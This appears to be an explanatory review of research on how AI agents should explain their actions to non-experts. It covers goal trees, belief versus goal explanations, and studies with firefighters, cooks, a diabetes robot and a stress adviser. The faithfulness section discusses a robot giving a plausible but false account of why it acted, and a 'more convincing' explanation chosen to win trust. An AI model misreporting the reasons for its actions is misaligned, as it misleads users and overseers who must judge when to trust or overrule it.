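# Which explanations people want from AI agents, and how to design explanations for non-experts

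## What it means for an AI agent to explain itself

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that books travel. When an agent does something unexpected, people tend to ask why, and the answer is an explanation. Research on producing these answers is called explainable AI. It began with the expert systems of the last century, which were programs that reasoned from a specialist's rules, and revived in the 2010s. Much of it deals with programs that classify data. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) surveys a smaller branch that deals with agents, whose behaviour runs over time and serves a goal. Most people who need these explanations are non-experts. They use an agent or are affected by it without training in how it works, although they may know the task very well.

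Researchers in the field have mostly relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2018) objected that the experts who best understand a decision-making model are poorly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Researchers can address this by asking laypeople or testing how well explanations work for them.

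### One action, five answers

Take an invented cleaning robot. One morning it leaves its charger and wipes the kitchen floor beside the fridge with a cloth pad. Its owner asks why. The robot could give any of these answers:

- a goal: "I wanted to remove a spill."
- a belief: "I thought there was juice on the floor."
- a valuing: "I preferred the quiet pad to the noisy brush."
- a mechanism: "My camera registered a shiny patch, the image classifier labelled it as liquid, and the controller started the pad motor."
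- a counterfactual: "Had the floor been dry, I would have stayed on the charger."

All five explanations can be true of the same action, so which one to give depends on what the listener already knows and wants to find out. An owner who can see the puddle learns nothing from hearing the robot's belief about it. An owner who bought the robot for its brush will be more interested in the preference, and a technician looking for a fault needs the mechanism. The robot could also combine the goal and the belief in one explanation.

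### How people explain what others do

Explanations that cite goals, beliefs and valuings describe a machine in the words people use for one another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when that makes sense. He distinguished three stances an observer can take to predict a system. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* explains that an observer taking the physical stance works from the system's actual state and the laws of nature. An observer taking the design stance relies on knowledge of how someone designed the system, often without looking inside it, for example to predict that pressing the green button will start the robot.

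The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, quotes Dennett's procedure. The observer works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its surroundings and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will pursue its goals based on those beliefs. A visitor who has never seen the robot's code can do this. When juice spills on the floor, the visitor assumes that the robot has registered it and is there to keep the floor clean, and steps out of the way. Whether the robot "really" believes anything does not matter on this view. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that what counts is whether treating the system as though it had beliefs and purposes lets an observer predict it, as it does with good chess computers.

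Dennett's account is about prediction. To describe how people explain actions, most research on agents uses the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory, which starts from the difference between causes and reasons. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) illustrates this difference with a student who wants to do well in a test. That wish can explain both why the student studied all night and why the student felt nervous. It is the student's reason for choosing to study, but only a cause of the nervousness, which the student didn't choose. In Malle's theory, reasons are the contents of mental states in light of which someone formed an intention. Anyone who cites a reason assumes that the person acting was aware of it and that it made the action sensible. For example, someone might decide to run because they want to get fitter and believe that running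 will make them fitter.

People can also explain an action by giving the background of the person's reasons. "She is lazy" may explain why Kim did not vote, even though Kim probably didn't think of her laziness as a reason to stay at home.

*Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (Knobe and Malle, 2002) lists beliefs, desires and valuings as the kinds of reason. Malle's manual for classifying explanations, *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (2000), gives a test for each. A desire can be fulfilled, a belief can be true or false, and a valuing, such as enjoying skiing, cannot be fulfilled, true or false. AI researchers usually write "goal" where Malle writes "desire". They have also narrowed the idea of a valuing, which in *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) takes the form of a preference for one option over others.

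The line between background and reasons is not always clear. If a planning program picks one action over another because it costs less, Miller counts the explanation as background, since a constant concern with cost resembles a personality trait. Winikoff and colleagues would treat the same preference as a reason. Their view seems to fit better when a program compares its options as it chooses, because the comparison is then part of the decision.

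Onlookers can work out an agent's goals more easily than its beliefs. Anyone watching a robot wipe a floor can guess that the goal is a clean floor, but it is much harder to guess whether the robot had registered juice, water or a shadow. Malle and colleagues argue that desires follow from general social rules and show in a person's movements, whereas beliefs often reflect one individual's view of the circumstances, the options and the likely results. Their first study, which fits this argument, asked 139 students to recall the last time they had explained their own behaviour and the last time they had explained someone else's. Where the students gave reasons, they cited an average of 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires for their own actions, compared with 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires for other people's.

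Limited information is probably not the only reason to cite beliefs, because doing so also makes an agent look good. A belief draws attention to the agent's knowledge and deliberation, including the options it rejected, while a desire draws attention to what the agent wants and therefore lacks. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) extend the point to machines, suggesting that a wish to present a robot as rational could be a motive for citing its beliefs. People who favour belief explanations in a study may therefore have learned something they could not have guessed, or they may just like robots that seem thoughtful.

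"Because there was juice on the floor" and "because I thought there was juice on the floor" give the same reason. According to Malle and colleagues, a speaker who leaves out "I thought" endorses the belief, while one who includes it hints at doubt. A robot whose camera sometimes mistakes shadows for puddles could include "I thought" to warn its owner that it may have been wrong.

### Inside a BDI agent

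Some programmers build agents out of these concepts. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent stores its beliefs about its surroundings, the goals it may pursue and the course of action it has committed to. The programmer gives it a set of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When a trigger occurs, the agent picks a plan whose condition matches its current beliefs and carries it out. If that plan fails, the agent tries another that applies.

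A goal tree shows the whole arrangement. The main goal stands at the top and branches into subgoals, and the actions hang at the bottom. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, attach to each subgoal the conditions for adopting it, and read the tasks in the tree as goals and the conditions as beliefs. The cleaning robot's tree could have five nodes. The notes in brackets mark what each node contributes when the owner asks why the robot wiped the floor with the pad:

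- Keep the kitchen floor clean. (Main goal: gives a broad goal explanation.)
  - Remove the spill, if there is liquid on the floor. (Subgoal: gives the nearest goal explanation. Its condition gives the belief explanation.)
    - Wipe with the pad, if the pad is clean. (The action in question. Its condition gives a second belief.)
    - Scrub with the brush, if the brush is fitted. (The rejected option: gives the valuing.)
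  - Vacuum the crumbs, if there are crumbs on the floor. (Gives nothing here.)

The program runs from the top. The robot believes that there is liquid on the floor and sees no crumbs, so it adopts the goal of removing the spill. That goal needs only one of the two actions below it. The pad is clean and the brush is fitted, so either action would work, and the robot picks the quieter one because it has a stored preference for quiet.

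Changing one condition and running the tree again produces a counterfactual. Strictly, this counterfactual is about the robot's belief. If the robot had not *believed* that the floor was wet, it would have stayed where it was. The mechanism lies outside the tree, in the camera, the classifier and the motor code.

This design is attractive because the same structure produces both the behaviour and the explanation. Harbers and colleagues contrast it with Debrief, an earlier system for training simulators, which worked out what a virtual character must have believed without access to its actual beliefs. Sado and colleagues describe how a BDI agent can log its beliefs, goals and actions, then use the log to explain itself when asked. Winikoff and colleagues have written an algorithm that extracts the reasons from a goal tree.

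### Choosing among true answers

Even this small tree contains more reasons than the owner wants to hear, and a working household robot's tree would be far larger. Three findings in Miller's review are relevant to choosing which reasons to give.

People rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a great many, and their biases influence which ones they select. A list of every belief and goal behind the wiping would be accurate, but hardly anyone would read it.

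Explanations are also contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, called the foil, even when they don't mention the foil. Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. That is a good explanation if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. In the robot's case, the foil determines which node answers the question. If the owner means "why wipe, when you could have stayed on the charger?", the belief about the juice answers it. If the owner means "why the pad and not the brush?", that belief doesn't help because it supports both tools equally, and only the preference for quiet answers the question. A foil is an alternative *outcome*, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes a *cause* and reports what would have followed.

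People often leave the foil out, so a designer has to ask for it or guess it. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) has the user state it, then reconstructs the relevant decision from a record of the agent's run. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that some why-questions come from plain curiosity and that answering them requires an unbroken causal story.

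Finally, explanations are social, in that the explainer fits the answer to what the listener seems to know already. In one set of experiments that Miller reports, people left a belief unexplained when it was already clear from the listener's point of view. To do the same, a robot would need some model of what its owner knows, such as whether the owner has seen the puddle. Miller also says that probabilities satisfy people less than causes do, so "the patch was 90 per cent likely to be liquid" would be a weak answer on its own.

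Nearly all of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller's argument for applying it to machines depends on people also explaining machines in mental terms, and there is some evidence that they do.

### What studies measure

To find out whether an explanation is any good, researchers measure at least six different things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it |
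|---|---|
| Preference | Participants choose between explanations or rank them. |
| Rated usefulness or satisfaction | Participants score an explanation on a scale. |
| Felt understanding | Participants report how well they think they understand the agent. |
| Tested understanding | Participants predict what the agent will do, or answer questions that have right answers. |
| Trust | Participants report how much confidence they have in the agent. |
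| Appropriate reliance | Researchers check whether participants follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. |

When Winikoff and colleagues asked people to rank five explanations, the ranking showed which one people preferred, but not whether it was good. Ratings avoid that problem but have their own. Kopecka and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how useful an explanation was in helping them understand the robot's action, which combines usefulness and felt understanding in a single number. After a pilot with 55 people, they also had to clarify that the question was about the usefulness of the explanation, not of the robot's action.

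People can feel that they understand a system without being able to show that they do. Sado and colleagues cite experiments by Hase and Bansal on whether explanations help people predict what a system will do. The explanations that people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict.

Trust needs the most careful interpretation of the six, because more trust is not always better. If the robot often mistakes shadows for juice, an explanation that raises the owner's confidence in it does harm. Appropriate reliance is a more demanding measure, and testing it requires a task in which the agent is sometimes wrong.

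### Faithfulness

None of the six quantities measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. Suppose the robot wipes beside the fridge at ten every morning, with its camera off, and then says it thought there was juice on the floor. The fridge leaks, so there is usually a puddle. The owner may prefer this explanation to every other, find it useful, feel well informed, trust the robot, and even predict correctly that it will come out when the floor is wet. All of this would be the same if the explanation were true, because the owner sees the action and hears the explanation but never sees the process that produced the action.

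Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires examining the system, or changing the supposed cause to see whether the behaviour changes too, for example by drying the floor before ten. Tests of understanding and reliance can expose a false explanation only if they happen to include a case like the dry floor. A faithful explanation can still be useless to a layperson, as a printout of the classifier's arithmetic would be.

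Miller makes a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification shows why the decision was good and need not describe how the system reached it. He also suggests that when the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. Such an explanation may suit whoever deploys the agent, but it is bad for a user who has to decide when to overrule the agent.

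### Where the goals and beliefs come from

How far anyone can count on faithfulness depends on where the goals and beliefs in an explanation come from.

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a programmer wrote the beliefs and goals into the program. For example, a robot's belief that there is liquid on the floor is a stored item, and the robot would have acted differently without it, so an explanation read from the log is probably faithful. The explanation can still mislead by leaving things out. It also depends on how the programmer divided up and named the goals. Harbers and colleagues point out that two models with different structures can behave identically but generate different explanations.

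Other agents have no such items to read. If a neural network learned to clean floors by trial and error, an onlooker or a separate explaining program supplies the explanation "it wants to remove the spill". Sado and colleagues note that explanations constructed after the fact need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Such explanations may still predict the agent's behaviour well, which is all Dennett's test requires. Another forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, defends the same approach to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and calls the stance practically indispensable for evaluating them by their behaviour.

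A language model can also make statements about itself. If one controlled the cleaning robot, it could write "I wiped the floor because I saw juice", exactly what a BDI agent might print. But the model generates this sentence like any other output, and the wording doesn't show whether the juice affected the action. Listeners usually assume that human speakers know their own reasons, though Knobe and Malle write that people know them "or believe they know" them. We don't yet have grounds to assume the same of a language model, so the robot's owner would have to test the explanation by drying the floor and seeing whether the robot still wipes it.

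## Training firefighters and cooks: the first tests of goals against beliefs

Harbers and colleagues developed their goal trees for training simulators, which firefighters, naval officers and negotiators use to practise tasks that involve other people, such as teammates or opponents. Human experts can play these roles, but they are scarce, so developers use software agents instead. These agents can't explain their actions. If a virtual firefighter ignores an order, the trainee doesn't know whether it misunderstood or refused, and so can't tell whether to speak more clearly or give a safer order next time. An instructor could explain the agent's behaviour, but the training would then still need an expert.

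Earlier explanation systems for simulators solved only part of this problem. One from 2004 reported a character's location and health but not its reasons for acting. Its successor could give those reasons if the simulation stored them, but simulations often didn't. As far as Harbers and colleagues knew, nobody had tested such explanations on users.

### Five explanations from one tree

To explain an action, the program starts from that action and works back up the goal tree, selecting from the goals and beliefs on the way. Harbers and colleagues distinguished five candidates. For the cleaning robot that wiped up juice with its pad, they would be:

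- the nearest goal (G+1 in their notation): "I wanted to remove the spill."
- the higher goal (G+2): "I wanted to keep the kitchen floor clean."
- the nearest belief (B+1): "I thought the pad was clean."
- the higher belief (B+2): "I thought there was liquid on the floor."
- the next step (Gnext): "I wanted to mop the floor next", if the robot has to remove spills before it mops.

The owner would probably find the belief about the liquid most useful. It is two levels up here only because the programmer attached a separate condition about the pad to the action itself.

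Harbers and colleagues expected the best choice to depend on how the action relates to the goal directly above it. They used four relations:

- *all*: the agent must complete every item under the goal. A cook making batter adds flour, milk and eggs.
- *seq*: the agent must complete every item in a fixed order. The batter has to go into the pan before the cook can turn the pancake.
- *one*: the agent must complete exactly one item. The robot needs either the pad or the brush.
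- *if*: the agent completes an item only when it has a certain belief. The robot vacuums only if it thinks there are crumbs.

Each action takes its type from this relation, so wiping with the pad is a "one" action.

### Instructors, newcomers and cooks

The researchers ran three studies in 2009 and 2010. In each, working agents generated the explanations that participants judged.

Eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy took part in the 2009 study. Each spent about 20 minutes in a simulator, commanding the response to a fire on board a ship. They then received a list of 12 actions by characters in the scenario and wrote an explanation of each that they thought would help trainees understand it. Afterwards they went through the list again and, for each action, picked the most useful of four explanations taken from the agents' trees.

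In the next study, reported in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) recruited 20 people who were new to firefighting. After a briefing about a house fire, the participants looked at 16 actions by the leading firefighter and picked the explanation of each that they found most useful for understanding the job. Newcomers can judge directly what helps them, which an instructor would have to imagine. The researchers did not ask them to write explanations because newcomers can't be expected to explain expert work well.

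*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, describes the third study, which was about making pancakes. The researchers chose a simple task so that they could easily find people who counted as experts, and they recruited 30. The participants explained 11 of a virtual cook's actions as they would to a student, then rated the virtual cook's own explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and naturalness. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and ten people saw each kind. At the end, participants saw the goal tree and marked the beliefs and goals they would use themselves.

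The instructors and newcomers chose as follows:

| Group and type of action | Nearest goal | Higher goal | Nearest belief | Higher belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors, "all" (3 actions) | 33% | 50% | 13% | 4% | not offered |
| Instructors, "seq" (9 actions) | 51% | 21% | 28% | 0% | not offered |
| Newcomers, "all" (5 actions) | 25% | 16% | 50% | not offered | 9% |
| Newcomers, "one" (4 actions) | 8% | 8% | 85% | not offered | 0% |
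| Newcomers, "seq" (4 actions) | 43% | 14% | 34% | not offered | 10% |
| Newcomers, "if" (3 actions) | 2% | 2% | 97% | not offered | 0% |

The cooks gave these average scores for usefulness, after the researchers had dropped one action from the analysis:

| Kind of explanation | "All" (3 actions) | "One" (3 actions) | "Seq" (4 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest goal | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Nearest belief | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
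| Next step | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The newcomers picked the nearest belief in 58 of 60 choices for "if" actions. The instructors mostly picked goals. The cooks rated the nearest goal above the nearest belief for every type of action, although the difference for "seq" actions was only 0.1.

The cooks rated even the best explanations close to the middle of the scale from 1 to 5. Harbers and colleagues describe these scores as above an average of 2.5, but the midpoint of the scale is 3.

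### Why the type of action matters

The newcomers chose beliefs far more often for "if" and "one" actions than for "seq" actions, probably because the beliefs are of different kinds. Harbers and colleagues point out that the belief attached to an "if" or "one" action usually concerns the surroundings, such as an event that has just happened or a tool that is available. For "all" and "seq" actions, the belief more often concerns the agent's own progress, such as having finished the previous step. A trainee learns much more from a firefighter who explains going upstairs with "I thought someone was up there" than from one who explains turning on the water with "I thought I had finished connecting the hose".

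Explanations that gave the next step show a similar pattern. The cooks rated them highest of all the explanations for "all" actions and lowest for the other two types of action. In the pancake tree, every "all" action belonged to a stage that had to come before another stage, so the next step told the listener what the work was for. The type of action affected which explanation people found useful, as Broekens and colleagues had predicted, but not in the way they had expected.

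### How much people say

People gave short explanations when they were free to choose what to include. The instructors wrote 88 explanations, of which 62 contained a single belief or goal and 26 contained two elements. The cooks marked an average of 1.7 elements in the tree, or 1.5 excluding one person who marked a great many. They often marked one belief and one goal.

Harbers and colleagues could classify every element in the instructors' explanations as either a belief or a goal. This supports building explanations from beliefs and goals, although the researchers acknowledge that other ways of classifying the same elements might also have worked.

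### Do newcomers need beliefs?

The two groups who knew their task tended to prefer explanations based on goals, unlike the group new to theirs, who leaned towards beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task explains the difference. They draw on Malle's view that beliefs are harder to infer than goals, a difficulty that should matter most to someone who has never fought a fire. Experts may prefer goals because they forget that trainees can guess them, or because they pay more attention to the bigger picture.

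The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the groups judged different mixtures of actions. Across all their choices, the newcomers picked a belief 63 per cent of the time and the instructors 25 per cent. The instructors judged no "if" or "one" actions, for which the newcomers preferred beliefs most strongly. Nine of the instructors' 12 actions were "seq" actions, and for those the newcomers also usually chose some kind of goal. Reweighting the newcomers' results to match the instructors' mixture lowers their share of beliefs to about 38 per cent, which narrows the gap from 38 points to about 13. The groups were also small, with 8 people in one and 20 in the other, and they judged different actions in different fires.

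The form of the question could by itself produce a gap that large. When the instructors wrote their own explanations, they used 52 beliefs and 62 goals, so beliefs made up 46 per cent. When the same people picked from a list of explanations for the same actions, the share of beliefs fell to 25 per cent. This may be partly because they could include both a belief and a goal in a written explanation, but had to choose between them on the list.

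Another difference between the groups is that the newcomers said what helped them, while the instructors said what would help a trainee. If the groups disagree, the instructors may have known better what a beginner needs to learn, because they had taught the subject. None of the three studies tested whether anyone understood the task better afterwards.

"One" actions provide the best support for the familiarity hypothesis. The newcomers chose the nearest belief for 85 per cent of them, whereas the cooks rated that kind of explanation 2.4 on average and the nearest goal 3.0. But each cook scored only one kind of explanation, and a few strict or generous raters in a group of ten can shift an average by that much. Making pancakes also differs from fighting house fires, because most of what a cook notices in a kitchen is visible to anyone. A belief about it therefore adds little, even for someone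 who has never cooked.

A better test would ask experts and newcomers the same question about the same actions. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, later showed the same explanations to adults and children and found that adults favoured goal-based explanations more than children did. However, age is not the same as familiarity with a task.

### Guidelines for building the tree

Harbers and colleagues drew several guidelines from the three studies but warned that the evidence was not conclusive. One was that an agent should, by default, give both the nearest goal and the nearest belief. The researchers had shown people only one element at a time, so they based this guideline on what people wrote and marked themselves. Later experiments with a household robot tested combined explanations directly.

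Two of the guidelines adjust the default for particular types of action. Under one of them, the agent should add the next step when it explains an "all" action in a stage that leads to another stage. This guideline is based on the cooks' ratings of three actions, but the newcomers chose the next step for only 9 per cent of "all" actions.

For a "one" action, the agent should give the higher goal instead of the nearest one. In the researchers' example, someone can get to the shop by bike or by car. "I want to go to the shop" is a useless reason for cycling there, while "I want to buy ingredients" is informative. The advice makes sense, but it comes from reasoning about the tree, not from the data. For "one" actions, the newcomers rarely chose either kind of goal, and they chose the two equally often. Neither goal explains why the person cycled instead of driving, so a listener who wanted to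 know that would still need a belief or a preference.

The other guidelines are that the tree's goals and beliefs should be meaningful and that the programmer should arrange them with care, because an agent can only explain itself with what the tree contains. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer show what happens otherwise, using a virtual job applicant they had built so that people could practise negotiating terms of employment. Their first tree followed the procedure of a negotiation. When the applicant proposed a 40-hour week, it explained that it wanted to explore both sides' wishes about working hours, because it wanted to explore all wishes. When it accepted a good offer, it explained that it wanted to go through the bidding phase.

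The researchers then rebuilt the tree around the applicant's personal aims. The new explanation for the 40-hour week was that the applicant wanted to work no more than that, to have time to prepare for a trip. The new explanation for accepting a good offer was that it wanted to travel round the world in a year. The applicant behaved exactly as before, but a trainee could now learn the reasons behind its choices. This was the purpose of the change, since people who are new to negotiating often ask what the other side wants and forget to ask why. The researchers judged the second set of explanations better by inspection and did not test them on users.

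This freedom to redesign the tree also creates a risk. Harbers and colleagues suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds, purely to make its explanations more informative. Such beliefs never change what the agent does, so citing one as a reason weakens the main advantage of generating actions and explanations from the same tree. This would matter for a real robot whose owner has to decide when to trust it, but it may not matter for a fictional character in a simulator, since the trainee is learning about firefighting or negotiation and not about the software.

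### Better informed, but no faster

A later study, *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), measured how explanations affected performance. Sixteen people played a computer game in which a person and an agent searched rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, so they had to coordinate by sending messages. Everyone played two rounds. In both, the agent reported what it had found and what it was doing. In one round it also gave its goal, for example that it was going to a room "to search for an orange block".

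Teams were no faster with explanations, averaging 596 seconds with them and 593 without, but people felt better informed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of what the agent was doing at 6.1 with explanations and 5.1 without. Fifteen of the 16 people thought the explaining agent gave the right amount of information, while ten thought the agent without explanations gave too little.

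Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of improvement. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as the explanations saved, and many players assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. The task may also have been so simple that players could usually work out the agent's goals from its actions. In both rounds, the agent had already reported its beliefs about the rooms to the players.

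## A diabetes robot for children and their parents

An agent that helps look after a child's health has to explain itself to both the child and the parents, who may want different explanations. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) compared the two groups in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, using a robot for children with type 1 diabetes. In this disease the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose.

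The robot was part of PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), a European project for children aged 7 to 14. Managing diabetes means measuring blood glucose at least four times a day, counting the carbohydrates in every meal and working out insulin doses. Parents can do this well for young children, so many children are unprepared when they take over at puberty. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project tried to teach children these skills earlier. The children met a small humanoid robot called Nao in hospitals and at diabetes camps. At home, an animated copy of the robot on a tablet offered quizzes, games and a diary. Each child chose personal goals with a health professional, such as being ready for a sleepover.

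### Two rules for picking a reason

The robot's goal tree had one branch for education and one for emotional support. If the child was in a good mood to learn, the robot taught something about diabetes. If the child was sad, the robot tried to cheer them up. The tree ended in nine actions, and the program could explain each one with either of two rules. The belief rule selects the nearest belief above the action in the tree, and the goal rule selects the nearest goal above it.

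In one of the actions, the robot tells a child that a reading below 4.0 millimoles per litre means a hypo, an episode of low blood glucose that can start with trembling and lead to confusion or seizures. Under the goal rule, the robot explains that it wants to teach the child how to detect and treat a hypo. Under the belief rule, it explains that it thinks the child doesn't know which readings indicate one.

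Anyone who hears one of these explanations can more or less guess the other. The belief is more specific because it shows why the robot chose this fact about hypos rather than another, but it also points out something the child doesn't know. A virtual firefighter's belief that someone is upstairs doesn't have this drawback, so a preference for goals here may be partly due to what this robot's beliefs were about.

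### Nine choices about Jimmy

The study took place at a diabetes camp in the Netherlands, with 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents. They worked in small groups but were not allowed to consult each other. The robot described nine actions it had taken for Jimmy, a fictional child with diabetes. After each one, it read out two explanations, one from each rule, and a laptop screen also showed them. The participants marked the explanation that best helped them understand why the robot had acted. The researchers varied the order of the actions and of the explanations between groups.

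Both children and parents preferred explanations that gave goals. Kaptein reports that the median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions (67 per cent) and the median adult for seven (78 per cent). Both results differed significantly from an even split (p = 0.007 for children and p < 0.001 for adults).

The researchers compared the two groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all 38 people by how often they chose goals and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The adults did (U = 112.5, p = 0.042, r = 0.33). This U value means that the adult chose goals more often in about 69 per cent of all possible pairs of one adult and one child, counting each tie as half.

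The researchers had predicted this difference from work on adult learning, which holds that adults want to know the aim of a lesson, while children assume it will be useful some day. Kaptein also suggests that the children may have been keener to see things from the robot's point of view, which would make its beliefs easier to understand.

The children and parents differed in role as well as age. The children had diabetes and the robot was built to teach them, whereas the parents were judging lessons meant for someone else. Parents have good reason to ask what a robot is trying to do with their child. A study that included adults with diabetes could separate the effect of age from the effect of being the learner. Both groups also knew the disease well, so their shared preference for goal-based explanations fits the idea that belief-based explanations are less useful to people who are familiar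 with a task.

Everyone in the study judged explanations about Jimmy. A child might react differently to hearing "you don't know how to correct your blood sugar".

### Three months at home

Kaptein also examined whether robots should mention emotions when they explain themselves. In an online experiment, 547 people watched a film of either a person or a robot coping with a distressing situation, then explained the behaviour in their own words. About three quarters of the explanations of the robot's behaviour had emotional content, compared with about four fifths for the person's. The researchers deliberately chose emotional situations, so people would probably mention emotions less often when explaining a routine task, such as a robot wiping a floor.

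The next experiment tested emotional explanations on children who used the PAL system for two and a half to three months. It involved 48 Dutch and Italian children aged 6 to 14, who rotated between three conditions:

- a plain goal explanation, which began with words such as "I want you to learn"
- an emotional explanation, which gave the same kind of goal but began with words such as "It would make me happy if you learn"
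- no explanation.

In the second phase of the experiment, the app showed a list of four tasks whenever a child opened it, and the animated robot recommended the one at the top. In the first two conditions, the robot added an explanation in the same speech bubble.

Kaptein expected explanations to make the children follow more of these suggestions, but they followed fewer. The 15 children whose results could be compared followed 23 per cent of suggestions without an explanation, 7 per cent with a plain one and 11 per cent with an emotional one. The overall difference between the conditions was significant (p = 0.037). Comparing each kind of explanation with no explanation gave p-values of 0.045 and 0.025, neither of which meets the stricter threshold of 0.0167 for three comparisons. In an additional test, Kaptein combined the results for the two kinds of explanation and found that the children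 followed 9 per cent of explained suggestions, significantly fewer than without explanations (p = 0.011).

Explanations had no significant effect on how long the children kept playing a quiz or how often they asked for another tip. The app also let children request explanations by pressing a question mark, but only three requested them in both styles.

The thesis chapter cautiously describes the result as a correlation. Kaptein goes further in a list of propositions accompanying the thesis, stating that not giving an explanation "can cause" children to follow suggestions more often. The design allows a causal conclusion because the app itself switched each child between conditions. But the study had only 15 children, and its clearest result came from an additional test.

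Kaptein gives three possible reasons for the result:

- The children didn't read the longer text, so they picked tasks more randomly.
- They read the explanation and decided that they already knew what the task would teach.
- The explanation made them stubborn.

Random picking alone doesn't explain the numbers well. A child who picks one of four tasks at random will pick the recommended one 25 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate *without* explanations. Closing the list also counted as not following the suggestion, but children picking at random would have had to close it nearly two thirds of the time to bring the rate down to 9 per cent.

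### Is compliance a good measure?

If the children skipped tasks because they already knew the material, the explanations worked. A child who can recognise a hypo and therefore turns down a quiz about hypos has used the explanation well. In the experiment, though, this counts as a suggestion not followed, while a child who follows every suggestion without reading the reasons gets a perfect score.

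This matters particularly for PAL because the project aimed to help children become more independent. Neerincx and colleagues write that a robot can support a child's autonomy by offering choices, giving reasons for activities and keeping pressure low. Designers of such a robot should expect children to turn down some of its suggestions.

Compliance is a good measure only if the suggestions are right for the person. Appropriate reliance would be a better measure. Here it means doing the tasks that teach something new and skipping the others. PAL already estimated how much each child knew to plan tasks, so researchers could use those estimates to check whether the suggestions children turned down would have taught them something new. Kaptein recommends sometimes asking children why they chose a task, which would also help tell informed refusal from stubbornness.

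A randomised trial with 49 children compared the PAL system with usual care. After three months, the children who used PAL had learned more about diabetes and improved more in self-care, but the researchers found no effect on glucose control. The trial tested the whole system, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

The explanations also had weaknesses. One task could serve many learning goals, and the program named one at random. A child might therefore hear about a goal they had already reached and skip a video that also taught something new. The emotional explanations didn't report any state of the system, because the program only replaced "I want" with "it would make me happy". Kaptein had developed a model of emotions for agents but did not use it here because the experiment required control over the exact wording.

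### An adviser that cites the user's reasons

PAL explained its suggestions by citing the robot's goals for what the child should learn. Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2021), in *Reason Explanation for Encouraging Behaviour Change Intention*, argue that an adviser should instead cite the user's beliefs and goals, since the user is the one who has to act on the advice. They draw on earlier findings that people are easier to persuade when a message connects with their own thinking.

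Researchers built a virtual adviser called Sarah to help university students reduce study stress. Sarah recommended joining a study group, exercising and meeting new people. Before each recommendation, it asked about the student's beliefs or goals, and the student picked an answer from a list, such as that studying in a group was a waste of time. When the student then asked why Sarah had made the recommendation, it referred to that answer with phrases such as "you think" or "you want to". It also explained how the advice could help and how to follow it.

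The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive explanations that cited their beliefs, their goals or both. The students rated how often they intended to do each activity, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), before and after talking to Sarah. Afterwards, they also rated their trust in Sarah out of 5.

| Average rating | Beliefs (33 students) | Goals (34 students) | Both (24 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
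| Intention to study in a group | 2.18 → 2.70 | 2.24 → 2.62 | 2.29 → 2.46 |
| Intention to exercise | 3.03 → 3.48 | 3.03 → 3.38 | 3.25 → 3.71 |
| Intention to meet new people | 2.55 → 2.97 | 2.56 → 3.00 | 2.54 → 3.13 |
| Trust in Sarah | 2.95 | 3.06 | 2.94 |

All the increases in intention were significant except the one for group study among students who heard both beliefs and goals. About half the students answered a survey three weeks later, and their intentions had not changed significantly since the conversation. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in their overall effect on intentions or trust.

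Abdulrahman and colleagues predicted that longer explanations reduce people's motivation, and they take the result for group study as support. The conversations that covered both beliefs and goals had about 35 per cent more words than those about beliefs alone and 29 per cent more than those about goals alone. Other experiments have found that full explanations can lower people's confidence. But the students who heard both kinds of explanation also showed the largest increases for the other two activities, which is hard to reconcile with a general effect of length. The best evidence for the prediction comes from students aged 20 or younger, whose intention to study in a group rose significantly less when they heard both.

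Trust mattered more than the kind of explanation. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a stronger intention to exercise or meet new people. However, the students rated their trust after the conversation, so liking the advice may have made them trust Sarah more.

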